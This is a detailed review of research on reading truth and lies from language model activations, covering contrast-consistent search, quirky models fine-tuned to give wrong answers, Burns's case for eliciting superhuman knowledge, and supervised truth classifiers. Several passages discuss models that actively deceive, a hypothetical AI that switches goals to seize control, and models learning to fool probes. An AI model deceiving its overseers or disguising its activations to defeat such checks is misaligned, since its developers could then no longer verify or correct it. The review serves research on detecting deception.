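The second experiment used a more natural distraction than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review's sentiment, and then asked for the model's own. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and were poor at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but it had to be repeated about five times for the instruction-trained T5.

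The probes may have found Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that they may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. Either explanation counts against claim 2, that the direction tracks what the model itself takes to be true. Only the first would show that a probe can pick up a character's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge.

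A third experiment addressed this by never stating Alice's opinion of the text. The task was to choose a passage's topic. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist and avoided the word. On new passages about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right answer, as did the probes on the instruction-trained T5. On the ordinary T5, the probes mostly learned whether the topic was a company.

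The result on Chinchilla deserves little weight because of the test's wording. The tested text ends with a report of what Alice says, and the prompt states that she won't say "company". A probe that marks her wrong answer as true may therefore be classifying the sentence correctly, since it is true that Alice says it. The effect also seems fragile, since *Cluster-norm* reports failed attempts to reproduce it on three other models.

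### How a distractor gets in, and a partial repair

It is odd that "Banana" can mislead CCS at all. The word appears in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel out when a probe compares them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, offers an explanation. Suppose the model also represents a combination of the answer and the added word, with one entry that is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise:

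| Text ends with | Combination entry | After normal CCS normalisation | After normalising each word group separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two texts in every pair now have opposite values, which is the pattern CCS looks for. Normal CCS normalisation subtracts the average of all the "positive" texts, but this leaves the entry unchanged because the values for the two words average to zero. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the value 1, so subtracting the group's average removes the entry. This step doesn't remove truth as long as each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

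The repair follows from this. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, which hides the difference between the right and wrong answer, and let a clustering algorithm sort the pairs into groups. They then normalise each group separately and train the probe as before. Nobody has to tell the algorithm what the distractor is. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the accuracies were:

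| Test | Method | Normal | With cluster normalisation | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair recovers more than half of the lost accuracy in three of the four rows. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions, particularly Alice's opinion, were somewhat weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

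Cluster normalisation can't help when the whole prompt causes the problem. Farquhar and colleagues had tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They preceded each question with an instruction to read it literally and avoid popular myths, phrased in one version as advice given to a "Professor Smith". This made the unsupervised probes on Chinchilla more accurate. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on a similar dataset, where the professor prompt raised CCS from 0.66 to 0.76 and PCA from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without cluster normalisation. Supervised probes scored 0.81 under every prompt. The activations therefore held the relevant information under every prompt, but the prompt changed how easily an unsupervised search could find it, and an investigator without labels would not know which prompt to trust.

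### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

These experiments show that a search without labels can miss the truth, but they don't show whether a model still represents the truth while it outputs something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of error when it contained Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he takes 22 + 59 to be 91.

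The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. If a probe had learned to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer, it would reproduce Bob's errors. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. They then expressed each result as a share of the gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers and one trained to give the correct answers.

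The best supervised method recovered 89% of this gap. In a harder version, which trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested only on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. This is the strongest evidence from 2023 that a probe can read something other than the output, so it supports claim 2 as well as claim 1. However, while probes on the middle layers kept giving the right answer, those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

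CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder version. It rarely copied the model's output, and its accuracy on Alice's prompts predicted its accuracy on Bob's well, which was less true of supervised probes. But these figures come from probes trained on Alice's easy questions, which people could have labelled anyway. When Mallen and colleagues trained on all the examples instead, which is possible for a method that needs no labels, CCS recovered only 15%, and PCA fell from 54% to 36%. CCS also did worse when the wording varied. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% with one prompt format and nothing with a mixture of formats.

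Bob's errors are also easier to catch than a real lie might be. The model makes them only when his name is in the prompt, so the probe can learn from other contexts, in which the model is reliably truthful. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead use one untruthful process everywhere, which happens to give correct answers on whatever people can check. A probe trained on those answers could learn to track that process instead of the truth, without revealing the difference. Since fine-tuning taught the models to give Bob's answers, the results also provide little evidence about claim 4, which concerns models that have a reason to hide the truth.

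### Unsupervised methods since then

Burns and colleagues had balanced their training data so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* pointed out that this balancing implicitly relies on labels, and showed that CCS can fail without balanced data. Mean normalisation may be one reason. Suppose a "truth" entry is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and "Yes" is right 90% of the time. The entry would average 0.8 for "Yes" texts and −0.8 for "No" texts. Subtracting these averages leaves the two texts for a typical question only 0.4 apart instead of 2, so another feature can more easily stand out.

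Work from 2025 has simplified the mathematics, but the method still depends on the feature being prominent. Schouten and Bloem (2025) recast CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy without a search from random starting weights. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes for a model's preferences between answers. Unsupervised probes needed the feature to be the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs, not just present in the activations, as supervised probes did. In larger models the feature became prominent at an earlier layer, so scale may help.

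The same difficulty affects unsupervised methods that don't use CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gave one such method pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as its designers expected, because that preference doesn't stand out to a model asked to judge poetry. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) then tested a range of methods on datasets that had unbalanced answers, questions the model couldn't settle, or prominent features other than truth. Every method did significantly worse than on ordinary datasets. Combining several unsupervised predictors or adding labelled easy examples sometimes helped, but not reliably.

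## The argument that the method could extend to models that know more than people

Burns designed CCS with future models in mind. In a December 2022 companion post to the paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, he argues that unsupervised methods could recover the beliefs of a model that knows more than people do. He calls this hypothetical model GPT-n, a distant successor to OpenAI's GPT-3. Burns describes the argument as a rough sketch and warns that he often changes his mind. The post contains no new experiments, so his argument rests on assumptions about what neural networks learn.

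If developers trained GPT-n to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it became good at predicting articles dated in the future, it would know things that no person knows. Burns thinks that nobody has a way, even in principle, to recover what such a model believes. Training it on human approval wouldn't solve this, because developers would have to either restrict it to claims that people can check, which would waste its other knowledge, or accept that it might learn to make false claims that evaluators approve of.

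Human feedback is more or less sufficient for GPT-3, so its success there is little evidence that it will work for GPT-n, a future model that knows more than people. An unsupervised method doesn't rely on human judgement, so it isn't weakened when the questions become too hard for people. Burns infers that if such a method works on human-level questions, it may also work on harder ones.

He also gives a reason the inference might fail. He guesses that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", whereas GPT-n might also represent what it takes to be true itself. If he is right, CCS found the human view in 2022 because it was the only view those models represented.

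Later work partly supports the case for unsupervised methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, describes a method that matched training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, maths and helpfulness. A chat assistant trained without supervision also outperformed a similar supervised one. But people can already label all of these tasks, so the results don't show whether such methods would work for models that know more than people.

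### Why there might be a truth direction to find

Burns's first premise is that truth is useful for predicting text. If a passage has been accurate so far, the next sentence will probably be accurate too, so tracking accuracy should help a model predict it. This is more directly a reason for the model to represent how reliable the author is than to represent what is true. One commenter suggested that a model might only represent what generally accurate authors would say, which would match the truth except where those authors share a mistake. Burns replied that this was probably right by default in many settings, but he thought that truth itself would improve predictions in at least some others, and that this would be enough.

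He also expects useful features to have a simple form, perhaps a single direction. In older systems that turned words into vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". Linear probes can also sort images into categories using networks trained without category labels. These results make a linear truth feature plausible, but they concern properties that people can already recognise.

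The last premise is that logical consistency, which CCS relies on, distinguishes truth from most other features. This premise has held up worst, because Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any yes/no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS losses.

*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an early online critique, had already suggested another way for CCS to go wrong. Suppose a feature is meant to show whether a text ends in "Yes" but is wrong 10% of the time. Its value is 1 for 90% of "Yes" texts and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for "No" texts. The average for "Yes" texts is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves 0.2 for most of them and −1.8 for the others. Normalisation therefore leaves the signs unchanged, and a probe can still usually recover the final word. When the critic raised this by email, Burns replied that the method seemed in practice to work rather than find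 "weirder features like this". Later experiments with planted words showed that it could also find weird features.

### Three worries about GPT-n

Burns doubted that CCS in its original form would find what GPT-n believes. He gave three reasons:

1. The method isn't reliable enough yet.
2. GPT-n might have beliefs without representing whether a given sentence is true. MuZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself board games, has superhuman concepts that have no connection to language.
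3. GPT-n will probably still represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that instead.

He expected further experiments to fix the reliability problem, so most of the argument concerns the other two.

In response to the worry about sentences, Burns hypothesizes that GPT-n will either represent whether an input is true, even when no person knows the answer, or be easy for developers to change so that it does, perhaps with a suitable prompt or a change in training. It would represent truth in the way that current models represent features that correlate with truth on ordinary questions.

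Burns starts with a thought experiment in which GPT-n can answer a set of questions that people can't. Someone puts several of these questions in a prompt with their correct answers, then adds a new question of similar difficulty. Burns predicts that GPT-n will continue with a correct answer, because all the earlier answers were correct. To do so, he argues, it must represent that this speaker tells the truth.

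The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that a probe would work. GPT-n would have to compare the earlier answers with its own knowledge, but the result of that comparison might not lie along a single direction, and it might not appear when an investigator shows the model an isolated sentence. Burns suggests that developers could then change the prompt or training until it does. He thinks it is much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to say whether it is.

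### Telling the model's beliefs from a human's

For the worry about human beliefs, Burns's post offers four more hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of "truth-like" features, meaning features that give opposite answers to a statement and its negation.
2. A modified CCS can find them all, for example by finding one and then searching for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with it.
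3. One of them is whether the input is actually true.
4. Further unsupervised tests can identify which one that is.

Burns measured the remaining work in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so two candidates need one bit and eight need three. He expected one to three bits to remain, but thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't make much difference.

In the simplest case, the only candidates are what a human would say and what GPT-n believes. Burns's solution, which he credits to Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, is to use questions that no human can answer. The human feature should give a probability near 0.5 on these, while GPT-n's own belief should be confident. Suppose that GPT-n understands chemistry well enough to predict how a compound will behave before anyone has made it. With invented numbers, the two features might give these probabilities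 for "yes":

| Question | What a human would say | What GPT-n believes |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Would new compound A dissolve in water? | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Would new compound B dissolve in water? | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The question about cats doesn't help, but the other two identify the right-hand column as GPT-n's belief. CCS would even favour that column if the investigator trained it on such questions, because probabilities of 0.5 for both "Yes" and "No" give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025.

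A commenter objected that people are often confident when they are wrong. In the SmartVault example, someone watching faked footage might be 97% sure that the diamond is safe while the model assigns a 97% probability to its being gone, so both features would show high confidence. Burns replied that investigators can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This deals with the objection, because an investigator can identify the right feature using the chemistry questions and then apply it to the diamond.

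The test becomes less reliable with a third candidate. Suppose GPT-n also represents the views of a quack chemist who is sure that every new compound dissolves in water. The feature for the chemist's views gives about 0.97 for both compounds. It is wrong about compound B but as confident as GPT-n's own belief, so the investigator can't tell from confidence alone which to trust. Someone could make compound B and try to dissolve it, and one commenter suggested a similar evaluation using scientific questions that researchers should soon resolve. But the results would be labels, which the method was supposed to do without. The investigator also needs questions that GPT-n can answer, and has no list of them.

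Burns did consider one other candidate feature, what a misaligned AI system would say. Suppose an investigator has found this feature and GPT-n's own belief but doesn't know which is which. The two disagree exactly where the simulated misaligned system lies. Burns supposes that this system has to keep track of its lies, so its representations should predict the disagreements better than those of the honest one. The investigator could measure this and discard the better predictor. A footnote adds the assumption that the simulated system doesn't know about the proposal. The test would not help with the quack chemist, who has no lies to keep track of because he believes everything he says.

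### How many truth-like features there could be

This argument depends on there being few candidates. Burns argued that a model has little reason to consider whether Bill Gates would agree with a random statement unless the prompt mentions him. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* counters that GPT models are good at role-play, so there could be hundreds of truth-like features, such as the views of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist or a superhuman liberal. By Burns's count, even 500 candidates would be manageable, because identifying the right one takes only about nine bits of information. It is harder to find tests that provide this information, because such characters could all be confident and coherent.

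Another commenter argued that the number could be astronomically large. Suppose a model with three-entry activations stores each of three facts in its own entry. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is at (1, 0, 0) and its negation is at (−1, 0, 0), and the other two facts use the second and third entries in the same way. Any probe whose weights are all 1 or −1 gives each fact and its negation opposite scores. There are 2³ = 8 such probes, and only the one with weights (1, 1, 1) marks all three facts as true. With 1,000 entries there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such probes, so choosing the right one takes 1,000 bits of information.

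The commenter didn't expect real models to store facts one by one, but thought they might store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. The same arithmetic would then apply to the groups. Someone replied that a network has too few parameters to contain so many features. The first commenter answered that the model doesn't need to compute these directions as separate features, because CCS searches only for directions with a low CCS loss.

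This answer seems right for CCS as published. Burns's hypothesis could still be true, because it concerns features that the model consistently represents, but the search would need a way to exclude arbitrary combinations. The commenter who raised the problem thought there might be ways around it.

### What Burns said the paper had not shown

The companion post is more explicit than the paper about the limits of the results. According to the post, the paper does not show that:

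- future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer;
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in current or future models;
- CCS can recover superhuman knowledge;
- CCS can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive, such as a Diplomacy agent or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals;
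- CCS is ready for real applications.

Burns noted that CCS sometimes did no better than guessing and seemed to work less consistently on autoregressive models such as GPT-J, which generate text one token at a time. He also repeated the paper's caveats about active deception.

In the list, Burns gives up claim 2, that the direction tracks what the model takes to be true, and claim 4, that the comparison still works when the model has a reason to hide what it takes to be true. He still claims that CCS classifies statements with surprisingly high accuracy without labels, and that it does more than recover the model's output. He wanted better tests of that last claim too, in which models lie more explicitly.

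He also assumes that GPT-n isn't actively deceptive, by which he means that it doesn't try to hide what it represents. It could still produce false outputs, including ones that contradict what it represents as true. But the assumption excludes much of what makes claim 4 difficult, because a model that is trying to mislead its developers and knows they read its activations has a reason to disguise those too.

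One commenter worried that the approach relied on incidental properties of neural networks. If developers trained a model to satisfy the probe, the model might learn to produce the right reading without being honest. Burns agreed that the proposal would not be robust to such training. He still considered the easier problem worth solving, because it shared much of the full problem's difficulty and could teach researchers a lot about it.

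### The reply that simplicity is what matters

The most detailed reply to the post appears to be Paul Christiano's, since Burns's answer mentions the commenter's "current thinking on ELK", the problem that Christiano's report had introduced a year earlier. The commenter agreed with most of the post but thought Burns overstated the importance of doing without labels. If truth lies along a single direction, the commenter argued, a simple supervised probe should find it too, because reporting the truth would be simpler than almost any way of faking it. If truth isn't represented simply, unsupervised methods mostly won't work either, so the core question is how simply a model represents truth.

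This framing is better, but a truthful report isn't always the simplest option. A human simulator is more complicated than a direct report if it has to work out what a person would believe. But Burns suspected that current models already represented "what a human would say" almost linearly. If GPT-n also stores its own belief as a direction, the two are equally simple, and researchers need some other test to tell them apart.

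The commenter was most concerned that GPT-n might not connect its beliefs to sentences, especially if it was no longer trained on human text. To study this, they wanted such methods tried on Go-playing systems, which have never been trained on true sentences. Burns said he was working on this sort of problem.

They also disagreed about how to interpret the paper's results. The commenter found it unsurprising that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers, since a model should have a clean internal representation of something close to what it is about to output. On that view, the important evidence is how much CCS outperforms those answers. Burns had expected such features to exist, but he was surprised that a search without labels could find them.

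The commenter estimated that CCS covers about half of the gap between zero-shot answers and the supervised probe. The share can be calculated as

(CCS − zero-shot) / (supervised − zero-shot)

The paper's averages give a lower figure. CCS gains 4.0 of a possible 16.5 points over the calibrated baseline, or 24%. The uncalibrated answers averaged a little under 63%, and CCS gains just over 8 of a possible 21 or so points over them, or 40%. CCS covers about half of the calibrated gap only on T5, with 49%, compared with 26% on GPT-J and 18% on UnifiedQA.

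The commenter thought that even half would look like a negative result if the supervised probe simply gave the model's honest answers. But a probe also learns the task from its labels, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with honesty. The corrected figures make the results weaker evidence for Burns's view than the commenter assumed, but how much weaker depends on how much of the gap is unrelated to honesty, which is unknown.

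### What the odds referred to

Burns put the probability of his representation hypothesis at about 75–80%. The hypothesis is that GPT-n will either represent the truth of even superhuman inputs much as current models represent truth-like features, or be easy to modify so that it does. He added that most of the probability came from the second possibility. Taken literally, this means he gave less than a 40% chance that GPT-n would represent truth this way without modification.

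The commenter thought a different hypothesis was more likely than not, that reporting the truth is simpler for a model than using its knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the training loss. They expected this to hold "at least for some time past human level". Burns guessed that the commenter might give Burns's hypothesis a probability of around 60%, so the two may not have disagreed much.

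Neither figure is the probability that a lie detector will work. Even if GPT-n represents truth along a direction, CCS could still find the human view, or fail to separate the model's beliefs from those of a character. Burns gave no odds for his four hypotheses about distinguishing these features. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

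### The interview

In January 2023, Burns discussed the work on the podcast The Inside View and explained why he cared so much about honesty. He said that every alignment failure that scared him involved AI systems deceiving people, and that if a model were always honest, its developers could simply ask it whether it was going to do something dangerous.

He also went beyond the post's working assumption and discussed a misaligned AI that lies. He thought it would be aware of its lies in some sense, so its activations should contain features that help predict when it lies. There might be a neuron for "Am I in deceptive mode?", or the system might use different circuits when it lies. Even if the signal was more complicated, a medium-sized neural network trained on the activations might detect it.

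A detector of this kind would look for lying directly, without comparing a truth reading with the model's output. Training it in the usual way would require examples of known lies, which CCS was designed to do without. Burns also offered no evidence that the signal would look the same in a model that had learned to hide it.

A commenter on the interview questioned whether the signal would always exist, since people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. A sufficiently capable AI might sincerely pursue its operators' goals and switch to other goals only when an isolated part of it detected a chance to take control. If asked before the switch about its plans, it would give an answer that matched everything the rest of the system represented. The commenter acknowledged that this would take precise self-modification, which near-future systems might not be capable of.

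## Classifiers trained on labelled true and false statements

Training a classifier on statements that people agree are true or false seems to avoid the main weakness of CCS, whose search does not specify which property to look for. Azaria and Mitchell trained such a classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which first appeared in April 2023. The classifier worked fairly well on statements about new topics, but they did not test the title's claim that a model knows when it is lying.

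### The true-false dataset and the classifier

Azaria and Mitchell wanted statements that were clearly true or false and had probably appeared in a language model's training data. They found no suitable collection, so they built one with 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote true sentences from tables of properties, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of them questioned.

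The classifier is a small neural network that reads the activations from one layer of the language model. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by a sigmoid that outputs a probability. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, which lets the network combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. A good score shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that it lies along a single direction.

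To check that the classifier hadn't just learned facts about one subject, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the topic they had left out. They repeated this for every topic, with three training runs each. Azaria and Mitchell's April preprint covers only OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and the published version adds Meta's later LLAMA2-7b. Both models have 32 layers. The average accuracies were:

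| Layer | OPT-6.7b (%) | LLAMA2-7b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5 | 71.1 |

Results also varied by topic. At LLAMA2-7b's best layer, the classifier scored 92.2% on cities but 69.4% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data contained much more about cities. If so, the scores partly reflect what the model knew, since a probe cannot recover facts the model never learned.

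Two comparisons make the result more convincing. An identical classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older language model, averaged only 54.3% accuracy, so the wording of the sentences probably didn't give the answers away. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training examples was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so the network couldn't simply memorise every example.

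Azaria and Mitchell write that their method gains nearly 20 points over asking the model directly, while CCS gains about 4. This third comparison is less informative because OPT-6.7b never scored above 52% when they asked it without giving examples, so almost any working probe would have shown a large gain.

### The title and the test

In the main experiment, the model read sentences written by people or a script and made no assertions of its own. The labels recorded whether those sentences were true. This tests claim 1, that activations separate true statements from false ones, using a non-linear classifier instead of a direction.

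A second experiment used sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model true statements, had it write a sentence after each, and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims. Three people checked these on the web and judged 48.6% of them true. The best classifier, which used activations from layer 28, was right on 63.6%. It tended to classify plausible sentences as true, so the researchers used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold than 0.5, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71.3%. GPT-4, given only the text, scored 84.4% on the 245 sentences.

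This is closer to how a lie detector would work, because the model produced the falsehoods. But nobody checked whether OPT-6.7b took any of the false sentences to be false. Many may have been mistakes rather than lies, such as "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day", which a small model could easily produce out of ignorance.

Azaria and Mitchell give three ways a model could produce a statement that it represents as false. First, a model writes one token at a time and can't go back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few ways to finish the sentence truthfully, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. Second, a sentence may have many correct endings, each with a low probability, and one wrong ending that is more probable than any of them. Third, programs often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they sometimes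 pick an unlikely wrong one. None of these explanations involves an attempt to mislead, and the paper's text is mostly about inaccurate information, not lying.

The researchers also describe a practical problem in the limitations section. They recorded activations for each sentence on its own, but in a long answer the activations also carry information about earlier sentences, some true and some false. They suggest subtracting the activations recorded after the previous sentence, but didn't try it.

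### Negated statements

The published paper lists the classifier's scores for some sentences outside the dataset. Only two of these contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier correctly gave them a low probability of being true. But a classifier that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would also have given them low scores.

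Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, tested negation properly. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and negated statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained only on affirmative statements from other topics. Then they tried an easier version, in which the training data also included the affirmative form of every test sentence and 550 negated statements about companies. The accuracies for scientific facts were:

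| Layer | Affirmative facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, with extra training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Accuracy in the middle column is below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would give a negated sentence the same score as the original. With 82% accuracy on the originals, it would get about 18% on the negations. The real probes scored between 18% and 50%, so they seem to have responded partly to something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as whether the earth and the sun belong together in a sentence about orbits.

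Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was very low, at most 0.013, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they report, the probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each kind were true.

Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised each group by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which should have hidden the grammatical form. However, the reported probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, which may still be able to use other differences between the two groups, such as correlations between entries. The failure also doesn't seem to be general, because CCS probes trained on statements and their negations did much better in later work on newer Meta models,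 reaching 84.8% on unseen topics in one test.

### The conceptual argument

More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann thought other properties would still coincide with truth on any statements people can label. For example, "We are morally responsible for our choices" can't be added to the dataset to separate truth from common belief, because nobody can confidently label it true or false.

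They also argue that a probe's output may not be the model's opinion, even when it is accurate. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe could turn information in the activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

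Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the first condition, but testing the second requires an experiment that changes the activations.

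They object to CCS because a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can be as consistent as one that tracks truth. This anticipates the proof that Farquhar and colleagues published that December. They also point out that CCS can't measure how confident a model is. If a probe gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, its loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce this to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

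Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless left open the possibility that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues had called such models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan had argued that a system that only predicts the next word doesn't make judgements. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that these arguments confuse a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Tracking what is true could likewise help a model predict text.

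The reply shows that beliefs are possible, and Levinstein and Herrmann claim little more than that. They note that in some environments organisms gain nothing from accurate beliefs, or from having beliefs at all, so whether a particular model has them is largely an empirical question. Among other experiments, they propose describing to a model an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The correct probability is 0.4, so the experiment would extend probing to statements that are not plainly true or false.

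### Cleaner statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) aimed to settle the dispute with better data. They considered some of the earlier statements confusing, so they wrote simple ones that a model was very likely to understand. These statements place large cities in countries, translate Spanish words, or compare numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also negated statements and joined them with "and" or "or". The paper came out in October 2023, but the figures below are from a later revision.

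One worry was that a probe might detect likely text instead of true text. In most datasets, true statements are also the more likely ones, but negation can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 across the Spanish translations and −0.89 across the negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using text with no factual content. These probes did worse than chance on the datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, so ordinary truth probes must have used something other than probability.

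Truth probes transferred well between datasets in the two larger Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters). Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. This is strong evidence for claim 1, because the two datasets share almost nothing except that their sentences are true or false. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data also made probes much better at classifying other negated statements.

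In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was roughly the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent more abstract concepts as they get larger, and that some represent something like "close association" at intermediate sizes. Beijing and China, for example, are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that had learned this feature would do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did.

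### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark also proposed a simpler way to find a direction. A mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new activation *x* as σ(θ · *x*). It needs no optimisation and avoids a problem with logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

In an invented example, a model adds (1, 0) to a statement's activation if the statement is true and subtracts it if the statement is false. It also adds or subtracts (2, 2) depending on an irrelevant feature, such as whether the topic is geography.

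| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score, weights (2, 0) | Logistic regression score, weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, geography | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, other topic | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, geography | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, other topic | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

Logistic regression classifies all four correctly, because its second weight cancels the irrelevant feature. The mass-mean probe gets two wrong, but only the mass-mean probe points in the direction the model uses for truth, (1, 0). When new statements resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean scores for this kind of interference. On the larger models, the uncorrected probe was about as accurate on new datasets as the other probes.

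### Changing what the model outputs

The difference between the two arrows matters when researchers change activations, not just read them. Marks and Tegmark first looked for which activations to change. They gave the model one prompt ending with the statement that Toronto is in Canada and another ending with the statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked it to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They then copied activations, one at a time, from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Besides the activations for the city's name and those just before the answer, the ones that affected the answer most were those over the statement's last word and full stop.

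In the main experiment, they showed the model a Spanish translation to label and shifted these end-of-statement activations along a probe's direction. They measured how this changed the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises it to 0.45 for the false ones, the effect is (0.45 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. A value of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

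| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
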